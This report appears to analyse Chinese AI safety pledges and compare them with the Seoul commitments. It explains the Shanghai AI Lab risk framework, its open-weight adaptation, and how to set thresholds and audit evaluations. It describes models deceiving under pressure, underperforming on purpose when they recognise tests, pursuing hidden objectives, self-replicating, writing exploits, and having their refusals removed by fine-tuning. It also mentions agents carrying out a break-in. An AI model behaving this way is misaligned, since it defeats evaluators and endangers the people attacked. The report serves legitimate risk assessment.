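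Moonshot AI, StepFun, Baichuan and Xiaomi were not on the list. Moonshot is probably the most important absentee. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), its Kimi K3 model came out just before the World AI Conference of July 2026 and added to the American debate about Chinese open-weight models. StepFun's absence is odder, because its co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a July 2025 scientists' statement calling for verifiable red lines on AI behaviour.

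Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that five more companies had joined by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026. An assessor cannot hold a company that hasn't signed to these commitments, but its absence doesn't show that it is careless.

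### What changed in July 2025

In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the upcoming World AI Conference in Shanghai an early test of the influence of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and said one thing to watch was whether concrete commitments would follow. On 26 July, CAICT and its partners released CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) at the conference.

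The first five commitments stayed essentially the same. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation. Companies agree to take part in global discussions of AI safety, share good practice in assessing and reducing risks, and help improve public understanding of AI. A company could show that it had met most of this commitment with records of meetings and training courses, which would reveal little about how safely it develops its models.

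The revised Commitment VI matters more for severe risks. Companies now promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to strengthen how they assess the potential abuse of AI in high-risk scenarios. Concordia AI points out that the drafters did not define these risks and removed the references to agents and embodied AI. The revision also dropped the phrase "uncontrollable elements". The new text is somewhat stronger on misuse and weaker on loss of control, even though CAICT presented frontier risk prevention as one of the additions. Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's president, warned at the same session that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The drafters may well have had those weapons in mind, but a company could reasonably read the text differently.

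It is also unclear which companies the new version binds. According to the preamble, CnAISDA's members launched it, and those members are mostly research institutions. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader replied under the article that the new text was a plan for future work, which no company had yet signed. CAICT's January 2026 report states how many signatories the December 2024 commitments have but gives no figure for the July framework. Without a list of companies that signed the July text, it is safer to hold each company to the original six commitments.

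CAICT announced that it would follow up on the commitments through disclosure and testing. Disclosure came first, in July 2025, when 18 companies described how they were carrying out the commitments. A public website summarises 43 of their practices, including team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies.

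Testing has moved more slowly. In January 2026, CAICT still described it as a future step, in which sandboxes and work with third parties could help confirm companies' disclosures. It also acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on what to test or how. CAICT's own safety benchmark has more than a million test items, and the 2025 version includes a section on frontier risks. But a benchmark score would not show whether a company has the safety team or incident plan it described.

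In July 2026, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another body under the same ministry, began recruiting companies and experts to build a new AI safety benchmark because it considered existing frameworks inadequate. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), the benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. This list suggests that weapons and loss of control will not be its main focus.

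### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). The companies promised, among other things, to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the AIIA signatories made no such promise.

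| Seoul commitment | Nearest AIIA commitment | Match |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | I and II: manage risk throughout the life cycle; red-team before release | Good, but nothing on considering outside evaluations |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether a model has crossed them | I: set "realistic" risk baselines | Missing |
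| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights | I, III and IV: outline mitigation measures; secure data and infrastructure | Partial, with no target level of risk |
| IV. Set out what happens at a threshold; do not develop or deploy if safeguards cannot keep risk below it | None | Missing |
| V. Keep investing in better risk assessment and safeguards | VI: safety research | Partial |
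| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | I: name a leader and set up a team | Good, except on resources |
| VII. Report publicly on implementation; share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as governments | V: disclose safety measures | Partial, with nothing on sensitive details |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders help to assess risks and compliance | Preamble: accept stakeholders' oversight | Mostly missing |

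Several of the closest matches come from the introduction to the Seoul text, which this table does not cover. There the companies affirm current best practices, including red-teaming, reporting a model's capabilities and limitations, research on risks to society, and using AI to address the world's greatest challenges. The AIIA signatories promise something similar on each point.

Commitments II and IV contain the main idea of the Seoul text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such promises "if-then commitments", in which a company decides in advance how it will respond if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and that none of its safeguards reliably prevent this. A Seoul signatory should already have published whether it considers such a risk intolerable.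 If it does, it cannot deploy the model. An AIIA signatory must have a safety team, test the model, outline its mitigation measures and inform the public of the risk, but it could still release the model after doing so.

The Seoul text also has weaknesses. It contains no thresholds, because each company sets its own, and companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why. A company could choose a threshold that no model is likely to reach. But it has promised to explain how it chose the threshold and to give examples of intolerable situations, which gives critics something specific to challenge. The text also says that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold.

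The AIIA commitments are more detailed than the Seoul commitments on data poisoning, user data and infrastructure. They also mention open-source releases, which the Seoul commitments do not, but the phrase "appropriate safety measures" is too vague to add much for a developer that publishes its weights.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 Seoul signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, as MLex (2025) reported. All three Chinese companies also signed the AIIA commitments, but an assessor can hold them to the stricter Seoul promises. The other 19 AIIA signatories have not promised in either text to set thresholds. By November 2025, the three Chinese companies and five other Seoul signatories had not published the safety frameworks they promised in the Seoul text, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for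 AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

### Are Chinese and Western promises converging?

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) makes the case for convergence. The Carnegie Endowment published it a month after the AIIA commitments. Some of the commitments' wording is so close to the Seoul text that Singer thinks Seoul directly inspired it. This would fit a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit.

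Singer also argues that AIIA pledges can anticipate regulation. The alliance's work in 2019 and 2020, including an industry self-discipline pledge, became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This is a good reason to take the commitments seriously even if they have little force today. But the precedent is weaker for catastrophic risk because those regulations, like the labelling rules, mostly concerned online content.

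Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text around the Paris summit, and two did so ten days after the article appeared. Singer also acknowledged that the red lines were missing. One possible explanation was that the government wanted AI to boost the economy and did not want to appear to overregulate it after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

The sceptical reply is that companies have agreed on the promises that constrain them least. A firm can appoint a safety leader and publish a description of its model without giving up any release, whereas a threshold could force it to give up a product. Singer co-wrote one of the more sceptical assessments. Elmgren and colleagues still say that the Chinese commitments closely mirror the Seoul text, but they treat compliance as the key indicator of how seriously Chinese developers take safety. *Reporting Back from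 WAIC 2026* includes conflicting views on how far attitudes have changed. Triolo saw a major change in Chinese thinking about AI safety since 2025, but Graylin reported that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

Some Chinese scholars also want safety pledges to be backed by evidence. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, accepts that a pledge without outside verification offers Washington little reassurance. Dong adds that, to Beijing, an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models looks inseparable from those companies' interests. On this view, copying a Western company's thresholds into the AIIA commitments would not be enough. Dong instead proposes that third parties run tests that others can repeat, before and after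 release.

The sceptics have the better argument about substance. The wording has clearly converged, but the drafters of later Chinese pledges have had at least two chances to add thresholds and do not seem to have taken either. The first was the July 2025 expansion, and the second was a self-discipline convention on AI agents that CAICT and 19 other organisations launched on 4 November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight measures. Some would improve security, user protection and internal governance, but about half mainly concern building the market, such as making agents work together across platforms and speeding up their use in industry. The founding companies, which now include Xiaomi, agreed to oversight by industry associations and the public. None of the listed measures would require a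 company to hold back an agent that proved too dangerous.

Part of the problem may be how Chinese institutions understand the Seoul text. CAICT summarises it as a promise to develop AI responsibly and complete specified tests before release, without mentioning thresholds. This summary makes the Seoul text seem much more similar to the AIIA commitments than it is. Yet CAICT clearly knows how thresholds work, since it recommends OpenAI's framework as an example. Chinese researchers have also written their own thresholds in the Shanghai framework, which came out at the same conference as the expanded commitments.

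## Applying the Shanghai AI Laboratory framework: thresholds, analysis and risk zones

The Shanghai framework includes a point at which a developer should stop, which is the main thing missing from the AIIA commitments. Under the framework, the developer of a general-purpose model decides which outcomes are unacceptable, looks for warning signs that the model is approaching them, and matches its safeguards to what it finds.

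Before the framework, in 2024, Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed a "45-degree law" for AI, with yellow and red lines. According to Concordia AI, the law calls for AI safety to improve in proportion to AI capabilities, like a diagonal on a graph. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, cited it as a leading example of Chinese thinking about frontier safety. But the law is more of a slogan than a test, and a developer can apply the lines more easily. Nobody has a common unit for safety and capability, and the two could improve in step while a model still became able to help someone build a weapon.

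Two companion documents show how the procedure works. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies version 1.0 to 18 models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapt version 2.0 to open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and explain parts of the original. They work at Concordia AI and Z.AI, which is listed among the AIIA signatories as Zhipu.

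### The six stages

Both versions have the same six stages. The last column gives the records that an auditor could reasonably ask for at each one.

| Stage | What goes in | What the developer decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Threat models, lists of known risks, past incidents | Which severe harms the model could contribute to | A risk register, with reasons for leaving anything out |
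| Thresholds | The risks on the register | Which outcomes are unacceptable, and which signs call for stronger safeguards | Red and yellow lines, dated before testing |
| Analysis | Test results, expert opinion, monitoring data | Whether the model has crossed a yellow line | A test report with methods, results and known weaknesses |
| Evaluation | The test report and the lines | Whether the model is in the green, yellow or red zone | A signed zone decision |
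| Mitigation | The zone decision | Which safeguards to add, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable | A safeguard plan and the results of retesting |
| Governance | All of these records, plus any incidents | Who may approve a release, who may stop it, and when to look again | Committee minutes, names and review dates |

The order of the second and third stages, setting thresholds and analysing risks, matters most. A developer that sets its thresholds after seeing the test results can put them just beyond what its model has done. An auditor can check for this by comparing the dates of the thresholds and the test report.

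### From a capability to a threat scenario

Version 2.0 covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. Risk identification narrows these categories to particular harms from a particular model. Tse and colleagues point to two established methods for this. A risk taxonomy is a structured list that makes it harder to overlook a whole type of harm, and a threat model describes how one harm would come about. When Shanghai AI Lab chose risks to test in 2025, it looked for harms that could escalate quickly, damage society severely and reach unusually far. Frequent but minor errors, such as giving wrong train times, would not meet these criteria.

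E-T-C analysis is the framework's method for building the threat model. Tse and colleagues define the three factors the letters stand for, which an assessor considers together.

- **Deployment environment (E)** is the setting in which the model operates and the constraints on it there. This includes who the users are, what the law requires, which other systems depend on the model and who is watching.
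- **Threat source (T)** is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It may be a criminal, but it may also be a misaligned model, a careless operator or an unexpected interaction between systems.
- **Enabling capability (C)** is what the model can do that makes the scenario possible, when it runs without additional safeguards.

The same test result can call for different decisions depending on where a model is deployed and who might misuse it. Suppose tests show that a model is capable of turning a published description of a software flaw into working attack code. If a bank gives the model to 20 of its own security staff on an isolated network, the main threat source is a dishonest employee, and the bank can watch for one. If a company offers the model to anyone with an email address, the threat sources include criminal groups that want to attack companies but lack someone to write the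 code.

The two cyberattack hazards in TC260 3.0 also differ in their threat source, which is a person attacking with the model's help in one case and an agent attacking without being asked in the other. Both may depend on the same attack code, so an assessor who recorded only that the model's cyber capability was high would miss the difference.

Assessors should pay particular attention to what Tse and colleagues call bottleneck capabilities, those that most directly determine whether the harm can happen. Criminals who already write convincing phishing emails gain little from a model that also writes them, but if they cannot move through a network after getting in, help with that step could make the attack possible. Identifying the bottleneck takes expert judgement, and this is probably the most consequential judgement in the procedure because it determines what the developer tests.

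E-T-C analysis has no formula for combining its three parts, so assessors can disagree about the result. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement over a separate test for each dimension. TC260's grading method leaves the same room for disagreement, but the Shanghai method at least requires assessors to write out a causal chain, so critics can dispute a specific link.

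### What the red and yellow lines measure

A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early-warning indicator. Shanghai AI Lab also describes yellow lines as concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to a red-line outcome. The two descriptions of yellow lines are compatible if the indicator is evidence that the scenario has become feasible, but they can lead to different tests. Anyone can score an indicator such as "solves half of the hacking exercises", but a scenario such as "a small criminal group could now break into a hospital" requires someone to argue that the evidence supports it.

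Red lines need even more interpretation. A developer cannot wait for mass casualties to find out whether its model has crossed one. When Shanghai AI Lab reported in 2025 that no tested model had crossed a red line, it can only have meant that no model made such an outcome realistic enough. How realistic is enough is a judgement, and a zone decision should state the standard behind it.

Version 2.0 sets red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Anyone holding a developer to one of these lines should quote its exact wording from that version. The table instead lists the tests that Shanghai AI Lab used as evidence under version 1.0 and how much each kind of evidence can establish.

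| Domain | What the laboratory tested | What an assessor can measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Getting into servers to find a hidden "flag"; going from analysis of a flaw to a working exploit without help | Flags found, exploits that work | Whether success carries over to a defended live target |
| Biological harm | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge and reasoning; refusal of improper requests | Scores, refusal rates | Whether lack of this knowledge was what held an attacker back |
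| Chemical harm | Hazardous knowledge and reasoning; refusal of improper requests | Scores, refusal rates | The same, plus access to materials and equipment |
| Persuasion | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Size of the shift | Whether the influence was unfair, and whether it would work on a large scale |
| Loss of control | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberate underperformance in tests; hidden objectives; self-replication | Contradictory answers, drops in score, working copies | What the model "believed" or intended |

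Cyber offence is the easiest domain to measure because an exploit either works or it doesn't, and another team can rerun it. Self-replication is similarly measurable because the laboratory defines it as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself, including its weights and software, on other machines without human supervision.

Deception is much harder. The laboratory defines a dishonest statement as one that contradicts the model's internal beliefs and is made with the explicit or implicit intent that a person accept it as true. A test can show that a model gives one answer under pressure and another without it, but calling this dishonesty requires an inference about beliefs and intent, which some researchers would resist. A developer could avoid much of the argument by basing its yellow line on behaviour, such as the proportion of cases in which the model reverses its answer.

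The name of a risk area can also be misleading. The laboratory's summary of its experiment on "uncontrolled AI research and development" describes models that appear to share their developers' objectives while secretly pursuing different ones. The name suggests a different risk, that AI systems will improve other AI systems faster than people can follow. A green result on the experiment would be weak evidence about the self-accelerating trend that worries TC260.

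The threshold for persuasion is hard to set. Shanghai AI Lab placed most of the models it tested in 2025 in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, which may well be correct given how good language models are at arguing. But if most of the industry's models are over the yellow line, following the framework would mean controlled deployment for all of them, and a developer under commercial pressure would probably dispute the threshold rather than accept the controls.

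In the biological and chemical tests, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said that stronger claims would need detailed threat modelling. This exposed a gap in the procedure, because the three-colour scheme has no category for uncertain results. The cautious course would be to apply yellow-zone safeguards until there is good evidence that a model belongs in the green zone. A developer should write that rule down in advance, because otherwise an unclear result just before a launch will tend to be treated as green.

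The laboratory did not assign a risk zone to collusion, in which several AI agents work together to commit fraud. It explained that the relationship between a single model's capability and risk is not enough to assess this risk.

### Analysing a model without being misled

Tse and colleagues recommend analysis before development, before deployment and continuously afterwards. The analysis before release informs the release decision, and monitoring after release informs the design of the next model.

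Developers usually have general benchmark scores already. Shanghai AI Lab ran 12 such benchmarks, covering coding, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following, knowledge and agentic tasks. It used its own OpenCompass platform and Inspect, an open-source tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, which should make some of the work easier for foreign evaluators to repeat. General scores help an assessor decide which models deserve closer attention, but they are weak evidence of whether a model has crossed a yellow line, because a model that excels at ordinary programming may not be good at breaking into a server.

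Tests of dangerous capability can score a model too low or too high. A model that refuses to answer will score too low, because the test has measured its willingness rather than its ability. The laboratory's biology tests cover both knowledge and refusal, and a careful report would keep those results separate. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms will also score too low. The framework classes this behaviour under loss of control, but it is a problem for every other domain too. A developer that finds it should distrust its own green-zone results on cyber offence and biology until it knows how far the problem extends. A model that looks up the answers or exploits a fault in the test environment will score too high.

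Assessors can look for all of these problems in the logs. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the same five domains as the red lines in version 2.0, included such an audit and found frequent signs of test awareness on some common benchmarks for misalignment and resistance to shutdown. It advised readers to interpret those results carefully. An auditor who receives a test report without such an audit should ask for one.

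### What each zone requires

Evaluation turns the analysis into one of three zones. The descriptions in the two companion documents are similar but not identical.

| Zone | Action in Shanghai AI Lab's report on version 1.0 | Action in Tse and colleagues' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Deployment with standard measures |
| Yellow | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment | Enhanced safeguards and authorisation |
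| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both until mitigation is adequate | Extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on development and deployment |

The red-zone wording matters most because a "restriction" could fall well short of a suspension. One sentence in a companion paper is not enough to conclude that version 2.0 relaxed the rule, but a developer that adopts the framework should say publicly whether it has promised a restriction or a suspension.

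Even the stricter wording lets a developer choose between suspending development and suspending deployment. Withholding release may be enough to prevent misuse, since outsiders would then have to steal the model to abuse it. It may not be enough to prevent loss of control, because a model can copy itself or deceive its testers inside the company. If a model enters the red zone for loss of control, a developer that cancels the launch but keeps training and using the model internally would arguably satisfy the "development and/or deployment" wording while leaving much of the danger in place.

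A model can also be in different zones for different risks. Shanghai AI Lab reports results by risk area and does not average them, which is right, because a good result on chemistry does not offset a bad one on cyberattacks. The strictest zone should presumably govern any measure that affects the whole model, such as the decision to release it. Other safeguards can be specific to a risk area.

For the yellow zone, version 2.0 relies on three main safeguards: identity checks on users, restrictions on model inputs and outputs through the developer's interface, and oversight of where and how customers deploy the model. These correspond fairly closely to E-T-C analysis. Identity checks reduce the number of threat sources, input and output restrictions limit how much of the capability users can access, and oversight changes the deployment environment. A developer can therefore check which link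 in its threat scenario each safeguard breaks. All three depend on the developer controlling access to the model, and it loses that control when it publishes the weights.

After adding safeguards, the developer tests again and repeats the process until the remaining risk is acceptable. A colour such as "yellow" could therefore describe either the model without safeguards or the product with them switched on. Two companies with identical models could accurately report different colours. An auditor should ask for both results and the version of the safeguards that the developer tested.

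Governance is meant to stop the people who want to launch a product from making these decisions on their own. Version 2.0 focuses on the developer's internal risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability. Evidence that these bodies have changed a decision, such as minutes showing that a committee delayed a release or asked for another round of tests, is far more useful than an organisation chart.

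### A cyber example with invented figures

Every name, threshold and test result in this example is invented. A company called Larch plans to offer a new model through an online service. Customers register with an email address, and the model can run programs and use the internet.

**Identification.** Larch's security team is most worried about criminals who extort money from hospitals. Hospitals often run old software, and an interruption can kill patients. In E-T-C terms, the environment consists of a public service with weak identity checks and poorly defended hospitals. The threat source is a group of five people who can send phishing emails and collect ransoms but cannot write their own exploits. The enabling capabilities are finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and moving through the network afterwards. Larch decides that writing the exploit is the bottleneck.

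**Thresholds.** The model would cross Larch's red line by making it realistic for such a group to shut down several hospitals at once. Larch also sets four yellow-line triggers and agrees in advance that meeting any two will put the model in at least the yellow zone.

**Analysis.** Larch runs each test on the model alone and again with the planned safeguards. In the third test, 4 of 30 comparable novices succeeded without AI.

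| Test (all figures invented) | Yellow-line trigger | Bare model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises solved, out of 100 | 50 | 58 | 24 |
| Working exploits for 40 known flaws | 12 | 17 | 4 |
| Novices who broke into a practice network with the model's help, out of 30 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Complete attacks on a simulated hospital with no human help, out of 20 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

**Evaluation.** The bare model meets three of the four triggers. It clearly helps people who could not otherwise write exploits, but it almost never completes an attack alone. Larch places it in the yellow zone.

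**Mitigation and governance.** Larch blocks requests to work on exploits unless the user has proved their identity, and it monitors accounts for signs of an attack in progress. A review board that does not report to the product team approves a release limited to 500 customers and sets a review after three months. The record of the zone decision includes the test figures, the reasons for choosing yellow over red, and the name of one board member who disagreed.

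That board member need not have been careless. There are at least four places where another competent assessor could reach a different result.

Larch treated one complete attack in 20 attempts as close to failure. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.1% to 25%. An attacker can also try more than one hospital. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An assessor who starts from that number may well choose red. Larch could reply that its red line concerns several hospitals at once, that failed attempts would alert defenders, and that the simulated hospital had no defenders. Twenty runs are too few to settle the disagreement, but further attempts would narrow the range.

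The definition of enabling capability refers to the model without additional safeguards, which supports Larch's choice to assess the bare model. An assessor who looks only at the product might call it green, because the model crosses none of the triggers with safeguards on. But the safeguarded figures depend on how hard the testers tried to get around the safeguards. If the testers made only ordinary requests, they show what an honest or lazy user would get. Concordia AI's DeepSeek assessment found that safety scores fell sharply when attackers adapted their methods to the model.

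Suppose the logs show that in 6 of the 20 simulated attacks, the model remarked that the hospital network looked artificial. One assessor might discard those runs and report one success in 14. Another might say that the model could have been holding back, so the result is only a lower limit on its ability. A third might find that the one successful attack used a password left in the test environment by mistake, and count no successes. I doubt any framework could make these assessors agree, though this one can make them explain their reasoning.

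Larch's scenario involves people, so the novice trial is the most relevant test. The difference between twelve successes and four is 27 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 48. A value near the bottom of that range would suggest a modest convenience for criminals, while one near the top would suggest a serious change in who can attack a hospital. An assessor concerned mainly with agents launching attacks by themselves would be less alarmed by the last row. Concordia AI drew the same distinction for DeepSeek's model, which could help users find and exploit flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target alone.

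Most of these disagreements are between adjacent zones, and the records would let an outsider see what caused them. This is an advantage over the AIIA commitments, which have no thresholds to disagree about.

### What version 2.0 changed

Version 2.0 keeps the six stages and the red and yellow lines, so a developer that built its procedures around version 1.0 would not have to start again. The clearest change is how the framework groups risks.

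| Version 1.0 (July 2025) | Version 2.0 (July 2026) |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cyber offence |
| Biological and chemical risks | Biological risks and chemical risks, named separately |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development; strategic deception and scheming; self-replication | Loss of control |
| Collusion | Not among the red-line domains that Tse and colleagues name |

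Naming biological and chemical risks separately is sensible, because attackers face different obstacles with each and a model may be much better at one subject than the other. The words "large-scale" and "harmful" seem to narrow the persuasion domain, possibly in response to the 2025 results, in which ordinary persuasiveness was enough to put most models in the yellow zone. The companion paper does not give a reason for the change.

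Combining several areas under loss of control makes results harder to compare over time. A 2025 finding of "green for self-replication" covers only part of what a 2026 finding of "green for loss of control" should cover, so an assessor should not treat the two as equivalent. Collusion may still belong to the systemic risks in version 2.0, but a developer that runs large teams of agents should not assume that the five red-line domains cover it.

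Even experts need to be careful with version numbers. Tse and colleagues abbreviate the Shanghai framework as "Framework 2.0". Later in the same paper, they discuss version 2.0 of the TC260 framework but cite version 3.0.

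## Adapting the procedure for models whose weights are published

The Shanghai framework's yellow-zone safeguards stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. This is a pressing problem for Chinese guidance because companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI dominate open-weight AI, as Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, points out.

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI, a major publisher of open weights, released their Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework. Tse and colleagues go through the six stages of version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, identify the steps that assume the developer still controls access, and suggest replacements. Their framework covers only models close to the frontier in risky domains, which would exclude most open models. Most of their recommendations follow from the fact that a developer can publish a closed model's weights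 later but can never recall them once published.

### Lower thresholds and a harder test

A company that hosts its own model can reduce risk by banning users, limiting how many requests each account makes or withdrawing the model. An open release has none of these controls, so Tse and colleagues recommend treating a capability as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

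Published weights also change what the developer should measure. The developer of a closed model can test it roughly as users will encounter it, but the developer of an open model should assess the most that a well-resourced modifier could get out of the weights, usually through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a modified model might do. Developers should therefore modify a copy themselves before release, measure what it can then do, and give auditors full access to the weights.

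In the earlier cyber example, the model from the invented company Larch solved 58 of 100 hacking exercises without safeguards and 24 with them. If Larch published the weights, an assessor could learn almost nothing about a determined attacker from the score with safeguards. Even the score without them might be too low, because nobody had yet tried to make the model better at hacking.

Z.AI's own models give some idea of how much further training can add to a published model. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a large body of data. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting real software flaws, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so someone else with Z.AI's skill and computing power might have achieved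 a similar gain. Testing GLM-5.2 only as released would have missed that potential.

If a developer has already measured the modified model, it should not also lower the threshold merely because people can modify the model, since that would count the same danger twice. It may still have reason to lower the threshold because more people will have access and nobody can monitor them. The developer should state in its safety case which version of the model it compares with which threshold.

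### Four kinds of actor

To decide who could realistically misuse a release, Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups.

| Actor | What they can do | What an assessor should test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and published ways around its safeguards | The model as released, against known attacks |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single machine | Whether its refusals survive cheap modification |
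| Professional teams | Retrain the whole model and build agents around it | The model with good tools and further training |
| Well-resourced actors | Add private data and computing power comparable to the developer's | The most capable version anyone could plausibly make |

The last column is an inference from their descriptions. One group can also help another. A professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The skill of the average user is therefore a poor measure of the risk from an open release.

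Tse and colleagues may underestimate the risk of less well-resourced actors misusing frontier open weights. The largest models are expensive to run and modify, and the paper concludes that misuse is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. But in its summary of Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that an individual could afford to remove the model's safeguards. The model card also lists 37 quantised versions, which are compressed copies that need less memory. Running a model with 753 billion parameters is still hard for most people, but it gets easier as others compress or host it.

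### Added risk compared with what?

Marginal risk analysis estimates how much risk a release adds. Publishing a model may do little harm if criminals can already get an equally capable tool. Tse and colleagues scale the precautions to how the model compares with the best closed models. Under their approach, a model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them needs only simplified tests and self-governance.

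The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar gap for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which in June 2026 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed model from February. Compared with closed models, GLM-5.3 added nothing to what AI could already do.

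GLM-5.3 was much more capable of attacks than the open models that attackers could already download. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2, was still 22 points behind GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, according to the *GLM-5.3* model card. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, according to Vonk. But attackers could not freely use the best closed models, and Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

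Misuse risk is better measured against what an attacker can use without supervision. Tse and colleagues seem to agree, since they say that an open model adds little risk if it copies capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. But their three levels of precaution are based on comparisons with closed models, whether or not attackers can access them. A model could be well behind the best closed models and still be the most dangerous one available for download. An auditor should ask to see both comparisons.

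A developer that compares each release only with the previous open one could justify a long series of small increases in risk. The framework addresses this with a periodic review of the cumulative trend. A fixed baseline, such as the tools attackers had in a given year, would make the total increase easier to see.

### How much harm a society can absorb

The open-weight framework adds a fourth factor, societal resilience (R), to the E-T-C analysis of deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harms caused by AI. Secure software, screening of DNA orders and public education about false information all increase it. A release crosses the threshold when the other three factors together create more risk than society can absorb, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year could be acceptable in two years.

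This improves on looking at capability alone, because open models can also help defenders fix flaws, and a fixed flaw is of little use to attackers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models refused to help. Z.AI says its models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

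Published weights spread beyond the society whose resilience the developer assessed. A bank in Shanghai may patch its systems within days, while a clinic elsewhere runs software that nobody has updated for years. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a dispute about this problem. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic named Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

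The framework has no measure of resilience and does not specify whose resilience counts, so a developer eager to publish could cite almost any improvement in defence as justification. It would be safer to judge resilience by the more vulnerable places the model will reach, and to count only defences that already exist. For cyber risk, useful evidence would include how many of the flaws the model can exploit have patches and how many users have installed them.

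### Which safeguards survive release

Developers have to do more before release because they can do so little afterwards. The table summarises the evidence that Tse and colleagues collect.

| Safeguard | Does it survive? | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering hazardous material out of training data | Largely | Filtered models resist harmful retraining far better than models patched later, with no loss on unrelated tasks |
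| Training the model to refuse | Poorly | A small amount of further training can undo it, sometimes by accident |
| "Unlearning" dangerous knowledge | Poorly | Current methods tend to hide knowledge without removing it |
| Training that resists tampering | Uncertain | Promising, but nobody has made it reliably robust |
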